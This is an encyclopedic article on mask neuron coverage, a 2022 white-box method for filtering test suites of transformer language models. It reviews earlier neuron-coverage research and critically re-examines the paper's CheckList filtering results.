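# White-box testing of NLP models with mask neuron coverage (Sekhon, Ji, Dwyer and Qi, 2022)

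## Coverage testing of neural networks before the paper, 2017 to early 2022

Mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER) measures how much of a language model's internal behaviour a set of test sentences exercises. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues proposed it in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (2022), where NLP stands for natural language processing. They developed it for transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, and used it to shrink sets of test sentences, compare benchmarks and pick extra training data.

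MNCOVER is a form of white-box testing, in which the tester looks at a model's internal values. In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In both, the tester runs the model on a set of inputs, called a test suite, and counts the failures, which are the inputs the model gets wrong. The goal is to find the faults, the underlying defects, and a single fault may cause thousands of failures. The argument for any coverage measure is that a test suite that exercises more of a system's internals should expose more of its faults. By early 2022 several research groups had checked this for neural networks, and most of their findings were discouraging.

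### From code coverage to neuron coverage

In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of a program that the test suite runs. Statement coverage counts instructions, and branch coverage counts the paths out of each "if". Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning, and some industries require a minimum. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for two critical levels of software.

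The same count of executed lines is nearly useless for a neural network. A network's code is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that runs in full on every input. The quality of its answers depends on the weights, the numbers set by training, and no line of code corresponds to them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested fifteen networks that classified images, detected malware or steered cars. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of each network's Python code. The same inputs activated at most a third of any network's neurons, and no more than 1.5% in the three large image classifiers.

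The lower figure is neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on one number of its own, its output. Pick a threshold $t$, such as 0, and call a neuron activated if its output goes above $t$. The neuron coverage of a test suite $T$ is the share of the network's neurons $N$ that at least one test activates:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

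The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it, but the experiments clearly count it if at least one test does. In the paper's toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. A second picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input, so an inactive neuron indicates a learned rule that has not been tested. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, one image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. This suggests that activation patterns depend on the content of the input, but not that activating more neurons exposes more faults.

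DeepXplore also generated tests. It started from an input on which several networks agreed and changed it in small steps, both to make one network disagree with the rest and to push a neuron that was still inactive over the threshold. Disagreement replaced human labels, since it meant that at least one network was wrong. In one run from 2,000 digit images, adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but raised the average pixel distance from the starting images from 238 to 283. Two more runs showed the same pattern. Pei and colleagues counted this as a success because tiny edits to a single bad image can produce many failures with one root cause. They were right to distinguish failures from faults, but pixel distance does not count root causes either. The experiment therefore shows that the tests were more varied but leaves open whether they exposed more faults.

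A single threshold is also a blunt instrument. Once one test has activated a neuron, nothing that later tests do to it can register. Ma and colleagues therefore split each neuron's range of values into bins. They first ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron. They then cut that range into $k$ equal bins and counted the bins that the test suite reached. This is k-multisection coverage. With $S_i^n$ for the $i$-th bin of neuron $n$ and $\phi(x,n)$ for the neuron's output on test $x$, the coverage of the whole network is

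$$\mathrm{KMNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \phi(x,n) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

For example, a neuron whose outputs on the training data ranged from 0 to 1 could be given ten equal bins. If three tests produce outputs of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.47, the first two fall in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 and the third falls in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, so the tests cover two of the ten bins, or 20%. A fourth test with an output of 0.18 would leave coverage at 20%, while one with an output of 0.93 would raise it to 30%. An output of 1.2 would fall in no bin, and DeepGauge has separate measures for values beyond the training range. Ma and colleagues used many more bins than this example, either 1,000 or 10,000 per neuron.

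Researchers could use coverage to generate tests as well as to score them. DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, used it to generate tests for networks that predict a car's steering angle. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the method as a greedy search that combines image transformations to increase neuron coverage. The new images had no labelled steering angles, so DeepTest relied on the assumption that a harmless change to an image should leave the angle roughly the same.

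### Whether coverage predicts faults

The first evidence for k-multisection coverage came from DeepGauge itself. Ma and colleagues took the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added 10,000 adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. Coverage rose in nearly every setting, including from 39.7% to 52.3% in one small network. Ma and colleagues reasoned that, because the added images exposed defects, higher coverage potentially means a better chance of finding defects.

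The second suite was also twice as large, which confounds the comparison. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, controlled for suite size on a network that classifies small photographs. A suite of 5,000 ordinary images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

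They then fixed the suite size. For each of nine dataset-model pairs, they made 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing natural and adversarial inputs at random, and tested whether suites with a larger adversarial share had higher coverage. They used several attack methods per pair, which gave 29 cases. The correlation between k-multisection coverage and adversarial share was at least moderately positive (0.4 or above on a scale from −1 to 1) in one case (3.45%) and negative in thirteen (44.83%). For DeepXplore's original neuron coverage, the correlation never reached 0.4.

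Chen and colleagues attribute this to adversarial inputs producing neuron values in the same ranges as natural inputs, so that dividing those ranges into bins does not separate the two. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from 2019, had already made much the same point. It argued that adversarial examples are found throughout the finely divided space that the bins create, while natural samples fill it only sparsely. On this view, earlier successes at finding faults probably came from the search for adversarial inputs and had little to do with high coverage.

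Surprise coverage did better in the same study. It measures how far the model's internal values on a test lie from its values on the training data, rather than which neurons or bins a suite reaches. One version correlated at least moderately with the adversarial share for five of the nine pairs. But when Chen and colleagues lowered one upper limit in the calculation and rechecked four pairs, most of the correlations turned negative.

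The share of adversarial inputs is only a proxy for what a tester wants to know, so they also counted failures in suites of natural inputs alone. No coverage measure correlated even moderately with failures in these suites. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because many of the models made few mistakes on natural inputs, as Chen and colleagues point out. Random suites of equal size then have almost the same failure rate, which leaves very little variation for coverage to predict.

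In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage instead of measuring the coverage of existing test suites. They added a term that rewards evenly spread activation to two standard methods for producing adversarial examples, so that idle neurons would fire. With eight models and many settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, then correlated neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the model. Of 64 correlations, two were positive and strong, and 33 were negative. Coverage was no better as an indicator of realistic images. Of 64 correlations, one was strong in the hoped-for direction, and 44 went in the opposite direction.

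The design may explain part of this. The method has to both activate neurons and fool the model, and giving more weight to the first goal leaves less for the second. Average attack success fell from 65% with no weight on the coverage term to 35% with the largest. The study is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test suites built in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation, not of causation, and say they do not regard neuron coverage as useless. They also mention that earlier work on ordinary software had failed to find the expected correlation between code coverage and defect detection, so the analogy that inspired neuron coverage was weaker than it seemed.

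Two other lines of work examined the quality of the model. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image classifiers, of which they trained 25 from scratch and retrained 75 with adversarial examples added. For each model, they measured coverage on the dataset's standard test suite and computed the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to an input must be before the model's answer can change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with that score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Because the study varied the model and kept the test suite fixed, it gives only indirect evidence on whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults.

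Their second result is closer to how developers use tests. Dong and colleagues measured how much adding adversarial examples raised a test suite's coverage and how much retraining on those examples changed the model's robustness. They found no positive correlation between the two for any coverage measure. They offer a plausible explanation but warn readers to treat it with caution. Fixing a bug in a program repairs the faulty part, whereas retraining a network can produce what is in effect a new model, with no guarantee that the old defect is gone.

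*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) also studied retraining. It compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with methods that follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the output. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeated that work. Both papers found that coverage-guided generation was less effective than following the gradient at uncovering defects and at making the model more robust.

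These studies counted failures or measured robustness, but none counted faults. Even if a suite with high coverage found fewer failures, it might still find more distinct faults, as Pei and colleagues had hoped. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped misclassified inputs by similarity and counted each group as one fault. They rarely found significant positive correlations between coverage and the number of faults. The groups are estimates, since nobody can inspect a network to confirm that two mistakes share a cause, but this study comes closest to the right question of whether higher coverage finds more distinct faults.

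Another weakness is that generated tests may not be valid inputs. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three test generators, including DeepXplore. They used a second model, which had learned what the training images look like, to judge whether each generated image was valid for the task. Many were not, and these invalid images inflated the coverage figures. Matthew Dwyer later co-wrote the 2022 paper.

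The introduction and background section of the mask neuron coverage paper cite Dola, Dwyer and Soffa alongside DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepGauge as work showing the benefit of coverage on simple networks, but mention none of the correlation studies. Sekhon and colleagues could have answered that those studies dealt almost entirely with images and that language might be different. The closest any of the studies came to language was a speech-recognition model that Chen and colleagues included, for which k-multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.51 with the adversarial share.

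### Testing language models

The leading method of behavioural testing for language models was CheckList, a black-box method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. CheckList produces test sentences in bulk from templates and transformations, each aimed at one type of behaviour. One transformation changes names. If a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews labels "Maria loved the flight" as positive, it should give "Susan loved the flight" the same label, and a different label counts as a failure. Other transformations add typos or swap locations. The tester then compares failure rates across transformations and models to find weaknesses.

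CheckList can generate any number of such sentences, but Sekhon and colleagues noted that it gives no way to tell how many tests are enough or which are redundant. In their illustration, the model's attention responds identically to "I liked the cabin crew", "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft", so the second and third sentences add nothing to the first. A failure rate over a suite full of near-copies can also mislead, because it depends on which kind of sentence the generator repeated most. Filtering out near-copies is a more modest goal than predicting faults. It also avoids some of the trouble with invalid inputs, since CheckList's sentences start from templates and rules that people wrote.

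To measure redundancy inside the model, Sekhon and colleagues needed a version of coverage that fits a transformer. A transformer cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. BERT-base, one of the two models in the 2022 paper, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer rewrites each token's vector using information from the other tokens. How much token $i$ draws on token $j$ is the attention weight $\alpha^{ij}$:

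$$\alpha^{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(W^q h_i)^\top (W^k h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of the two tokens, and $W^q$ and $W^k$ are tables of numbers that the model learned in training. Their product gives a score for how well the two tokens match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors in the product, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer then mixes the other tokens' vectors in those proportions, using a third learned table $W^v$:

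$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_j \alpha^{ij}\, W^v h_j$$

A small feed-forward network turns the mixture into the token's new vector, $h'_i$. Suppose the weights for "great" in "the crew was great" are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, in token order. The mixture for "great" then draws mostly on "crew".

Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel, with different learned tables for each copy, and the copies are called heads. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A sentence of four tokens has 16 ordered pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, so it produces 16 × 144 = 2,304 attention weights. In the image classifiers of DeepXplore and DeepGauge, a neuron has a fixed position and gives one output per picture. In a transformer, the number of values grows with the sentence, and each value belongs to a token or a pair of tokens. DeepGauge's bins can still be applied to these values,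 because each is a number that changes from input to input. With ten bins between 0 and 1, the weight of 0.6 that "great" gives to "crew" falls in the seventh. Sekhon and colleagues therefore call an attention weight an attention neuron.

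## How mask neuron coverage works

The four people who developed mask neuron coverage combined software testing with research on language models. Matthew Dwyer came from testing, and the University of Virginia credits him with more than 140 publications on program analysis, software specification and automated formal methods. Dola and colleagues, including Dwyer, had already warned in a 2021 study of invalid test inputs that a test suite with higher coverage is not necessarily better.

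Yangfeng Ji works on making language models interpretable. One theme in Ji's *Research Highlights from UVa ILP Group* is explaining a model's predictions through interactions between words. Yanjun Qi's group specialised in adversarial examples for text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software framework with 16 attacks from the literature. The BERT and RoBERTa models tested with MNCOVER also came from TextAttack. Arshdeep Sekhon, the lead author, was Qi's doctoral student from 2016 to 2022, according to Qi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). In *Relate and Predict*, Sekhon, Wang and Qi (2021) built a network that learns to predict and, at the same time, learns which input features depend on each other. The mask in MNCOVER uses a similar idea.

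In a project poster, Sekhon and colleagues argue that language models are now software in real-world use, but that off-the-shelf software testing methods do not apply to them. They hope to cut the resources testing needs "without reducing its error-detection effectiveness". Dropping near-identical tests would do this. A suite can lose half its tests and still expose the same faults if the lost tests only repeated others, but the tester needs a measure to distinguish repeats from new cases.

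### Counting units and bins

Sekhon and colleagues count two kinds of unit in a transformer. One is each single number in a token's vector, at every layer. The other is each attention weight. They divide each unit's training range into $B$ bins, as in k-multisection coverage, and call the resulting measure COVER:

$$\mathrm{COVER} = \frac{N(\mathrm{AWB}) + \lambda\, N(\mathrm{AAB})}{N(\mathrm{WB}) + \lambda\, N(\mathrm{AB})}$$

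WB stands for all the bins of the token vectors ("word bins") and AB for all the bins of the attention weights ("attention bins"). AWB and AAB are the word bins and attention bins that the tests reach. The scaling factor $\lambda$ sets how much an attention bin counts relative to a word bin. Suppose a test suite reaches 40 of 100 word bins and 20 of 200 attention bins. With $\lambda = 1$, COVER is 60/300, or 20%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 50/200, or 25%.

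The printed formulas add up bins for a single input. For a test suite, each bin has to count only once, however many tests reach it, or running the same test twice would raise coverage. The instructions for the released code, QData's *MNCOVER* (2022), use ten bins per unit and inputs of up to 128 tokens, and set "alpha", apparently the scaling factor, to 1.0.

BERT-base has about 1.28 million token-vector units (128 positions × 768 numbers × 13 layers, where the thirteenth is presumably the vectors that enter the first layer). Sekhon and colleagues print the same multiplication but mistakenly give the result as 0.1 million. The model has about 2.36 million attention weights (128 × 128 × 12 heads × 12 layers), which they round to 2 million. Attention weights make up 65% of all units, compared with about 95% based on the printed totals. With $\lambda = 1$, the token vectors supply more than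 a third of the bins.

With ten bins per unit, BERT has 36.4 million bins. A test gives each unit one value, so it can reach at most one of that unit's ten bins, or 10% of the total. Ordinary sentences cover far less. Sentences in SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences used in the 2022 experiments, average 19 words (Chen and Ji, 2020, *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*). If each word is one token and the empty positions do not count, a sentence of that length can reach at most 0.7% of the bins. A low COVER score is therefore normal, and depends as much on sentence length as on the quality of the tests.

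Attention weights also spread unevenly over their bins. The weights that one token gives to all tokens add up to 1, so in a sentence of 19 tokens they average about 0.05. If a weight ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, its lowest bin holds everything below 0.1, and at most nine of the 19 weights can be above that. Most attention weights will therefore stay in the lowest bin from one test to the next. Tests cover new attention bins mainly through the few strong links between words, which are probably the ones a tester cares about.

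Values outside the training range add nothing to COVER, so a sentence that produces such values may not increase coverage. DeepGauge has separate measures for these values, but the 2022 method does not.

### Masking unimportant words

COVER gives "the" the same importance as "great". Sekhon and colleagues object that this forces a tester to track millions of units, many of them almost irrelevant to the task. They therefore add two masks made of zeros and ones. The word mask $M_W$ has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and the interaction mask $M_A$ has one for every pair of words. A 1 marks the word or pair as important. MNCOVER counts a bin only when an important word or pair reaches it:

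$$N(\text{Mask-AWB}) = \sum_{l,t,d,b} M_W[x_t]\;\phi_w(h_{dt}^{lb}, x)$$

$$N(\text{Mask-AAB}) = \sum_{l,k,i,j,b} M_A[x_i,x_j]\;\phi_a(\alpha_{lk}^{ijb}, x)$$

$$\mathrm{MNCOVER} = \frac{N(\text{Mask-AWB}) + \lambda\, N(\text{Mask-AAB})}{N(\mathrm{WB}) + \lambda\, N(\mathrm{AB})}$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ of test $x$. The function $\phi_w$ equals 1 if the $d$-th number in that word's vector at layer $l$ falls in bin $b$, and 0 otherwise. $\phi_a$ does the same for the attention weight between positions $i$ and $j$ in head $k$ of layer $l$.

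If the masks for the sentence "the crew was great" keep only "crew", "great" and the link between them in both directions, two of the four words still count. That leaves 19,968 of the 39,936 vector values and 288 of the 2,304 attention weights.

MNCOVER uses the same unmasked denominator as COVER, so every value that the masks remove lowers the score, and MNCOVER can never be higher than COVER for a given test suite. A low score may mean that the tests missed important behaviour, or only that the masks removed a lot, so comparing scores between two models with different masks is risky. This is less of a problem when filtering tests, because dividing by a constant does not change which test adds more coverage.

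A reason not to mask the denominator is that the masks belong to words, while the units belong to positions. A position that holds "the" in one sentence may hold "great" in the next, so no unit is unimportant in every sentence. The masks help filter out what is irrelevant in a given sentence, but they don't shorten the list of millions of units.

MNCOVER applies the same word mask at every layer, which is crude. By the last layer, the vector for "the" has taken in information from the other words through attention. If the mask marks "the" as unimportant, MNCOVER discards that information too.

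### Learning the masks

The WIMASK layer learns both masks. Sekhon and colleagues insert it between the word embeddings, which are the vectors the model first looks up for each token, and the rest of the model. They freeze the model and train only WIMASK, which learns to hide parts of the input while keeping the model's answer the same. The parts it cannot hide without changing the answer are the important ones.

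It begins with pairs of words. Each pair has a trainable number $\gamma_{ij}$, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. WIMASK then draws a 0 or a 1 for the pair with that probability. (The paper's main text uses $\lambda$ for these numbers as well as for the scaling factor, but its appendix uses $\gamma$.) The pairs that draw a 1 form a graph, with words as points and pairs as lines between them. Each word's embedding $x_i$ then receives a contribution from its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$ in the sentence:

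$$e'_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} x_j W\right)$$

$W$ is a learned table of numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the graph links "great" to "crew", the vector for "great" now contains something of "crew". Next comes the word mask, which multiplies the whole vector by 0 or 1:

$$z_i = M_W[x_i]\; e'_i$$

A zero erases the word. The frozen model receives the vectors $z_i$ in place of the originals and makes a new prediction, $\hat{y}$.

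The aim comes from an approach called the information bottleneck. If $X$ is the input, $Z$ the masked version and $Y$ the prediction, training should maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. $Z$ should reveal as much as possible about the prediction and as little as possible about the rest of the sentence. These quantities are hard to compute exactly, so WIMASK minimises a loss built from bounds on them:

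$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(f(x), \hat{y}) + \beta_s \lVert M_A \rVert_1 + \beta_i\, \mathrm{KL}(M_W \,\Vert\, p_0) + \beta_g\, \mathrm{KL}(M_A \,\Vert\, p_0)$$

The term $\ell(f(x), \hat{y})$ is a cross-entropy loss, which grows as the new prediction departs from the original one, $f(x)$. It uses the model's own predictions rather than human labels, so the masks reflect what the model relies on even when it is wrong, which is useful for finding faults. The $\beta_s$ term counts the pairs in the sentence that the mask keeps, which favours a sparse graph. The two KL terms measure how far each mask's probabilities are from the prior $p_0$, which is Bernoulli(0.5), a fair coin toss. Sekhon and colleagues set all three weights to 0.001.

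For a word with probability $p$ of being important, the KL term is $\ln 2 - H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the draw. This penalty is 0 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.37 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.64 at $p = 0.99$. Because the penalty grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, training WIMASK should move $p$ away from 0.5 only where this helps to preserve the prediction.

The sparsity term covers only pairs of words, so nothing in the loss pushes a single word's mask probability towards 0 when the word makes no difference to the prediction. The probability for such an irrelevant word should therefore end up near 50%. For an irrelevant pair, the sparsity term and the prior balance at about 27%. Coverage needs fixed zeros and ones, but the paper does not explain how it converts the probabilities into them. With a cut-off at 50%, small random differences in training could determine whether many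 irrelevant words count.

Drawing zeros and ones also creates a problem for training. Training adjusts each number based on how a small change in it would affect the loss, but a small change in $\gamma_{ij}$ usually leaves the drawn 0 or 1 unchanged. WIMASK uses a standard solution, Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to $\gamma_{ij}$ and passes the result through a smooth function. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that behaves much like a random draw but responds to small changes in $\gamma_{ij}$.

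With WIMASK inserted, BERT gave the same answer as the original model on 99.31% of SST-2 test sentences and 99.77% of test items in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but different training, the figures were 97.36% and 99.66%. So the masks keep nearly everything these predictions depend on. This agreement does not show that the masks are selective, because it would also be high if they kept every word, and Sekhon and colleagues do not report what share of words or pairs their masks remove.

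### Related masks

The word mask closely resembles an earlier one that Ji designed with Chen. Both methods place a mask of zeros and ones after the embeddings, give each word the same mask entry wherever it occurs, and train the mask with an information bottleneck, a Bernoulli(0.5) prior and Gumbel-Softmax. Chen and Ji trained the mask and the model together because they wanted to make classifiers easier to interpret. WIMASK adds the mask for pairs and leaves the model unchanged. The 2022 paper does not cite Chen and Ji, although one sentence in its appendix describes training part of the word mask along with "the model parameters", which fits their method but not a frozen model.

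A year later, Sekhon, Chen and colleagues (2023) used almost the same two masks and loss in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*, but again trained the masks together with the model to make it more interpretable. They compared a version with both masks to one with only the interaction mask. Neither was clearly more accurate over four models and six datasets, and they recommended the simpler version for most uses. They also found that the learned links between words did not merely reflect how often the words occurred together. This is some evidence that an interaction mask can pick out meaningful pairs, though a model trained along with its mask can adapt to it, unlike a frozen model.

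The 2023 paper lists 16,190 different words for SST-2, which makes 262 million ordered pairs to learn. Even if all 6,920 training sentences had reached the limit of 50 words, they could have contained at most 17.3 million of these pairs, under 7%. The pair mask has no data on pairs that never occur in training, which could be a problem in testing. For example, the training data for a mask trained on film reviews may never have included "cabin" next to "crew". This affects the word mask less, because WIMASK uses a small network to calculate each word's probability from its embedding, and the network can also do this for words that weren't in the training data.

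### Filtering a test suite

Once the masks are fixed, Sekhon and colleagues filter the tests by adding them one at a time and discarding any that do not raise coverage. A stricter filter also discards tests that raise coverage by less than a threshold.

In a toy example of the rule, a model has two attention weights. Each weight has five equal bins between 0 and 1, for a total of ten. The filtering threshold is zero.

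| Test | First weight | Second weight | Bins reached without mask | Bins reached if the mask removes the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 (bin 1) | 0.55 (bin 3) | 2 of 10: keep | 1 of 10: keep |
| B | 0.15 (bin 1) | 0.58 (bin 3) | 2 of 10: drop | 1 of 10: drop |
| C | 0.45 (bin 3) | 0.57 (bin 3) | 3 of 10: keep | 1 of 10: drop |

Test B's weights fall in the same bins as test A's, so the filter drops B. Test C moves the first weight into a new bin, so the filter keeps it. If the mask marks the first word pair as unimportant, only the second weight counts. C then covers no bin that A hasn't already covered, and the filter drops it too.

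The filter selects tests without using whether the model passes or fails them. Suppose tests A and B fall in the same bins, but the model gets A right and B wrong because small differences between them change a borderline decision. If A comes first, the filter keeps A and drops B, so the failure is lost. If B comes first, the filter keeps the failure and drops A. More bins would separate the two tests but would also let more near-copies through. The method therefore depends on tests in the same bins mostly having the same outcome, a link between coverage and failures that had been hard to find in earlier studies.

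In a real model, a threshold of zero is very permissive. A 19-token sentence produces about 240,000 values in BERT, and the sentence passes if just one of them falls in a new bin. Sekhon and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 0.1 in one experiment. With ten bins per unit, a single test can add at most 0.1 to coverage, and after the first test almost none could add that much, so the thresholds probably refer to another scale, such as percentages.

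The link between units and positions also affects the filter. In "the crew was great", the word "great" is at position 4. In "honestly, the crew was great", it moves to position 6 if the comma is a token, and all its values now belong to different units. The longer sentence can reach many new bins even if the model handles the shared words identically. BERT applies the same learned tables at every position, so its 1.28 million vector units are 128 copies of 9,984 outputs. If a model mishandles "not", it will probably do so at many positions, and COVER counts the error at each position as new behaviour. Sentences from a single CheckList template avoid much of this problem, since most of their words stay in place, but a transformation that inserts words can make the filter treat an existing test as new.

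## What the paper's four experiments found

The filter is useful only if tests that reach the same bins mostly pass or fail together. Sekhon and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by filtering CheckList suites and comparing failure rates before and after.

### Filtering CheckList tests

Some CheckList tests include the correct label, such as "positive" for a sentence praising the cabin crew. For edits that should not affect the prediction, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020) count a failure only when the prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Their sentiment tests use tweets to airlines and short sentences about flights, which are fairly different from the film reviews in SST-2.

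Sekhon and colleagues applied 23 CheckList transformations to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. For each transformation, they measured the failure rate on 1,500 tests, then filtered the tests by coverage at ten thresholds and measured the failure rate on the remaining tests. They also ran a smaller version on QQP, with BERT only, nine transformations and 200 tests. That BERT model was trained on a different set of sentence pairs, MRPC, so some of its failures may come from the change of data.

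On SST-2, filtering with MNCOVER removed 63.57% of BERT's tests on average, and the failure rate rose by 13.78 percentage points. The paper's introduction presents these two figures, as 64% and 13%, as the main result. But the 13.78 points take the best of the ten thresholds for each transformation. The paper's tables also give averages over all ten thresholds, in small subscripts, and these are far less impressive:

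| Model and dataset | Tests removed | Change in failure rate, best threshold | Change in failure rate, average over thresholds | Transformations where the average rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 63.57% | +13.78 points | +1.55 points | 13 of 23 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 62.95% | +7.29 points | −1.85 points | 7 of 23 |
| BERT, QQP | 88.86% | +6.15 points | −0.33 points | 4 of 9 |

The counts in the last column are added up from the individual rows. Removing tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so the baseline for the averages is zero. Filtering by coverage did slightly better than random removal on one model and slightly worse in the other two cases.

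Picking the best of several small subsets inflates the failure rate even when the selection method is no better than chance. Suppose a model fails 10% of a large suite, and a tester draws ten random subsets of ten tests each. The average subset contains one failure, but there is a 95% chance that at least one subset contains two or more, and a 52% chance that at least one contains three or more. A tester who reports only the best subset will usually double or triple the failure rate by luck. The subsets in the 2022 experiment overlap, which weakens the effect, but strict thresholds can make them tiny. If only the first test is kept and the model fails it, the failure rate is 100%. The fair comparison for the 13.78 points would have been the best of ten random subsets, which Sekhon and colleagues did not report.

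In practice, a tester also cannot tell which threshold gives the highest failure rate without first finding out which tests fail, and by then the filter is no longer needed.

A few transformations produce most of the gain. At the best threshold, changing names and adding negative phrases account for 59% of BERT's total gain (calculated from the rows), and the median gain is only 3.27 points. Averaged over thresholds, three transformations have large gains: "used to, but now" (16.88 points), adding negative phrases (12.36) and changing names (11.73). The failure rate for the other 20 fell by an average of 0.27 points.

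The largest of those three gains may be an error. In "used to, but now" tests, a writer's opinion has changed and the present one should count. BERT failed 29.87% of the unfiltered tests and RoBERTa failed 52.73%. After filtering with COVER, the version without a mask, both models have the same reported failure rates, 53.30% at the best threshold and 46.27% on average. Two models with such different unfiltered failure rates are unlikely to match to two decimals on both figures, so one model's figures may be a copy of the other's. MNCOVER's best result is also 53.30% for both models. Without this row, BERT's average gain would fall from 1.55 to 0.85 points.

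The headline figures for size and failure rate also describe different filtered suites, so a tester using the filter could not expect to get both at once. For "change names", BERT fails 5.14% of the original tests and 100% of the filtered ones at the best threshold. A filtered suite containing only failures must be at least 94.86% smaller than the original, but the table gives a reduction of 62.84%. For sentences with two typos, the 10% reduction could raise the failure rate from 11.60% to at most 12.89%, but the table gives 16%. The size reductions are probably averages over thresholds, while the failure rates are the highest found at any threshold.

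The original suite sizes are uncertain. The example command in QData's instructions specifies 1,500 "change names" tests, but no whole number of failures out of 1,500 gives BERT's 5.14% failure rate. The same is true of four other BERT failure rates, so some suites were probably smaller.

The mask contributes very little. At the best threshold, COVER raises BERT's failure rate by 13.51 points, only 0.27 less than MNCOVER. Averaged over thresholds, the mask adds 0.45 points on BERT and 0.63 on QQP but subtracts 0.75 on RoBERTa. A tester could skip training WIMASK and get much the same results.

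In the paper's tables, COVER's size reductions for BERT and RoBERTa are identical to two decimals for 16 of the 23 transformations. This is hard to explain, because COVER depends on a model's internal values and so should find different tests redundant in different models. Exact duplicates in the suites could explain some of the match, since a repeated sentence adds no coverage in any model. But if duplicates account for most of the reduction, a tester could remove them by comparing the text, without looking inside the model.

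### Lost failures and lost faults

According to the abstract, MNCOVER makes suites much smaller "while retaining failing tests". Sekhon and colleagues cannot mean that the filter keeps all or even most failing tests. If it dropped 63.57% of a suite without losing any failing tests, the failure rate would rise to 2.7 times its original value. If the failure rate barely changes, the filter discards failing tests at about the same rate as passing ones.

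The clearest case is "protected: religion", which tests how a model treats sentences that mention a person's religion. BERT fails 96.83% of the original tests, and MNCOVER removes 89.67% of the suite. Even if BERT failed every remaining test, those failures would be only about 11% of the original ones.

The failing tests that MNCOVER removed may repeat a single fault, in which case losing them does no harm. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on reviews labelled only positive or negative, which, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, makes them poor at predicting "neutral". One CheckList transformation checks that a neutral sentence stays neutral when negated, as in "This aircraft is not private". In the 2022 experiment, BERT failed 97.93% of these tests, or about 1,469 out of 1,500. A handful of them would have exposed the problem, so nothing was lost when MNCOVER removed 46.03% of them.

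RoBERTa's results on negation probably have a similar explanation. It failed only 1.33% of the tests in which a negated sentence should be negative, but 95.40% of those in which it should not be. A model that treats almost any negation as a sign of negative sentiment would produce both figures, so one fault probably accounts for more than 1,400 failures. The fault may be specific to this copy of the model, since Ribeiro and colleagues reported a 2.6% failure rate for their own RoBERTa on what appears to be the same kind of test.

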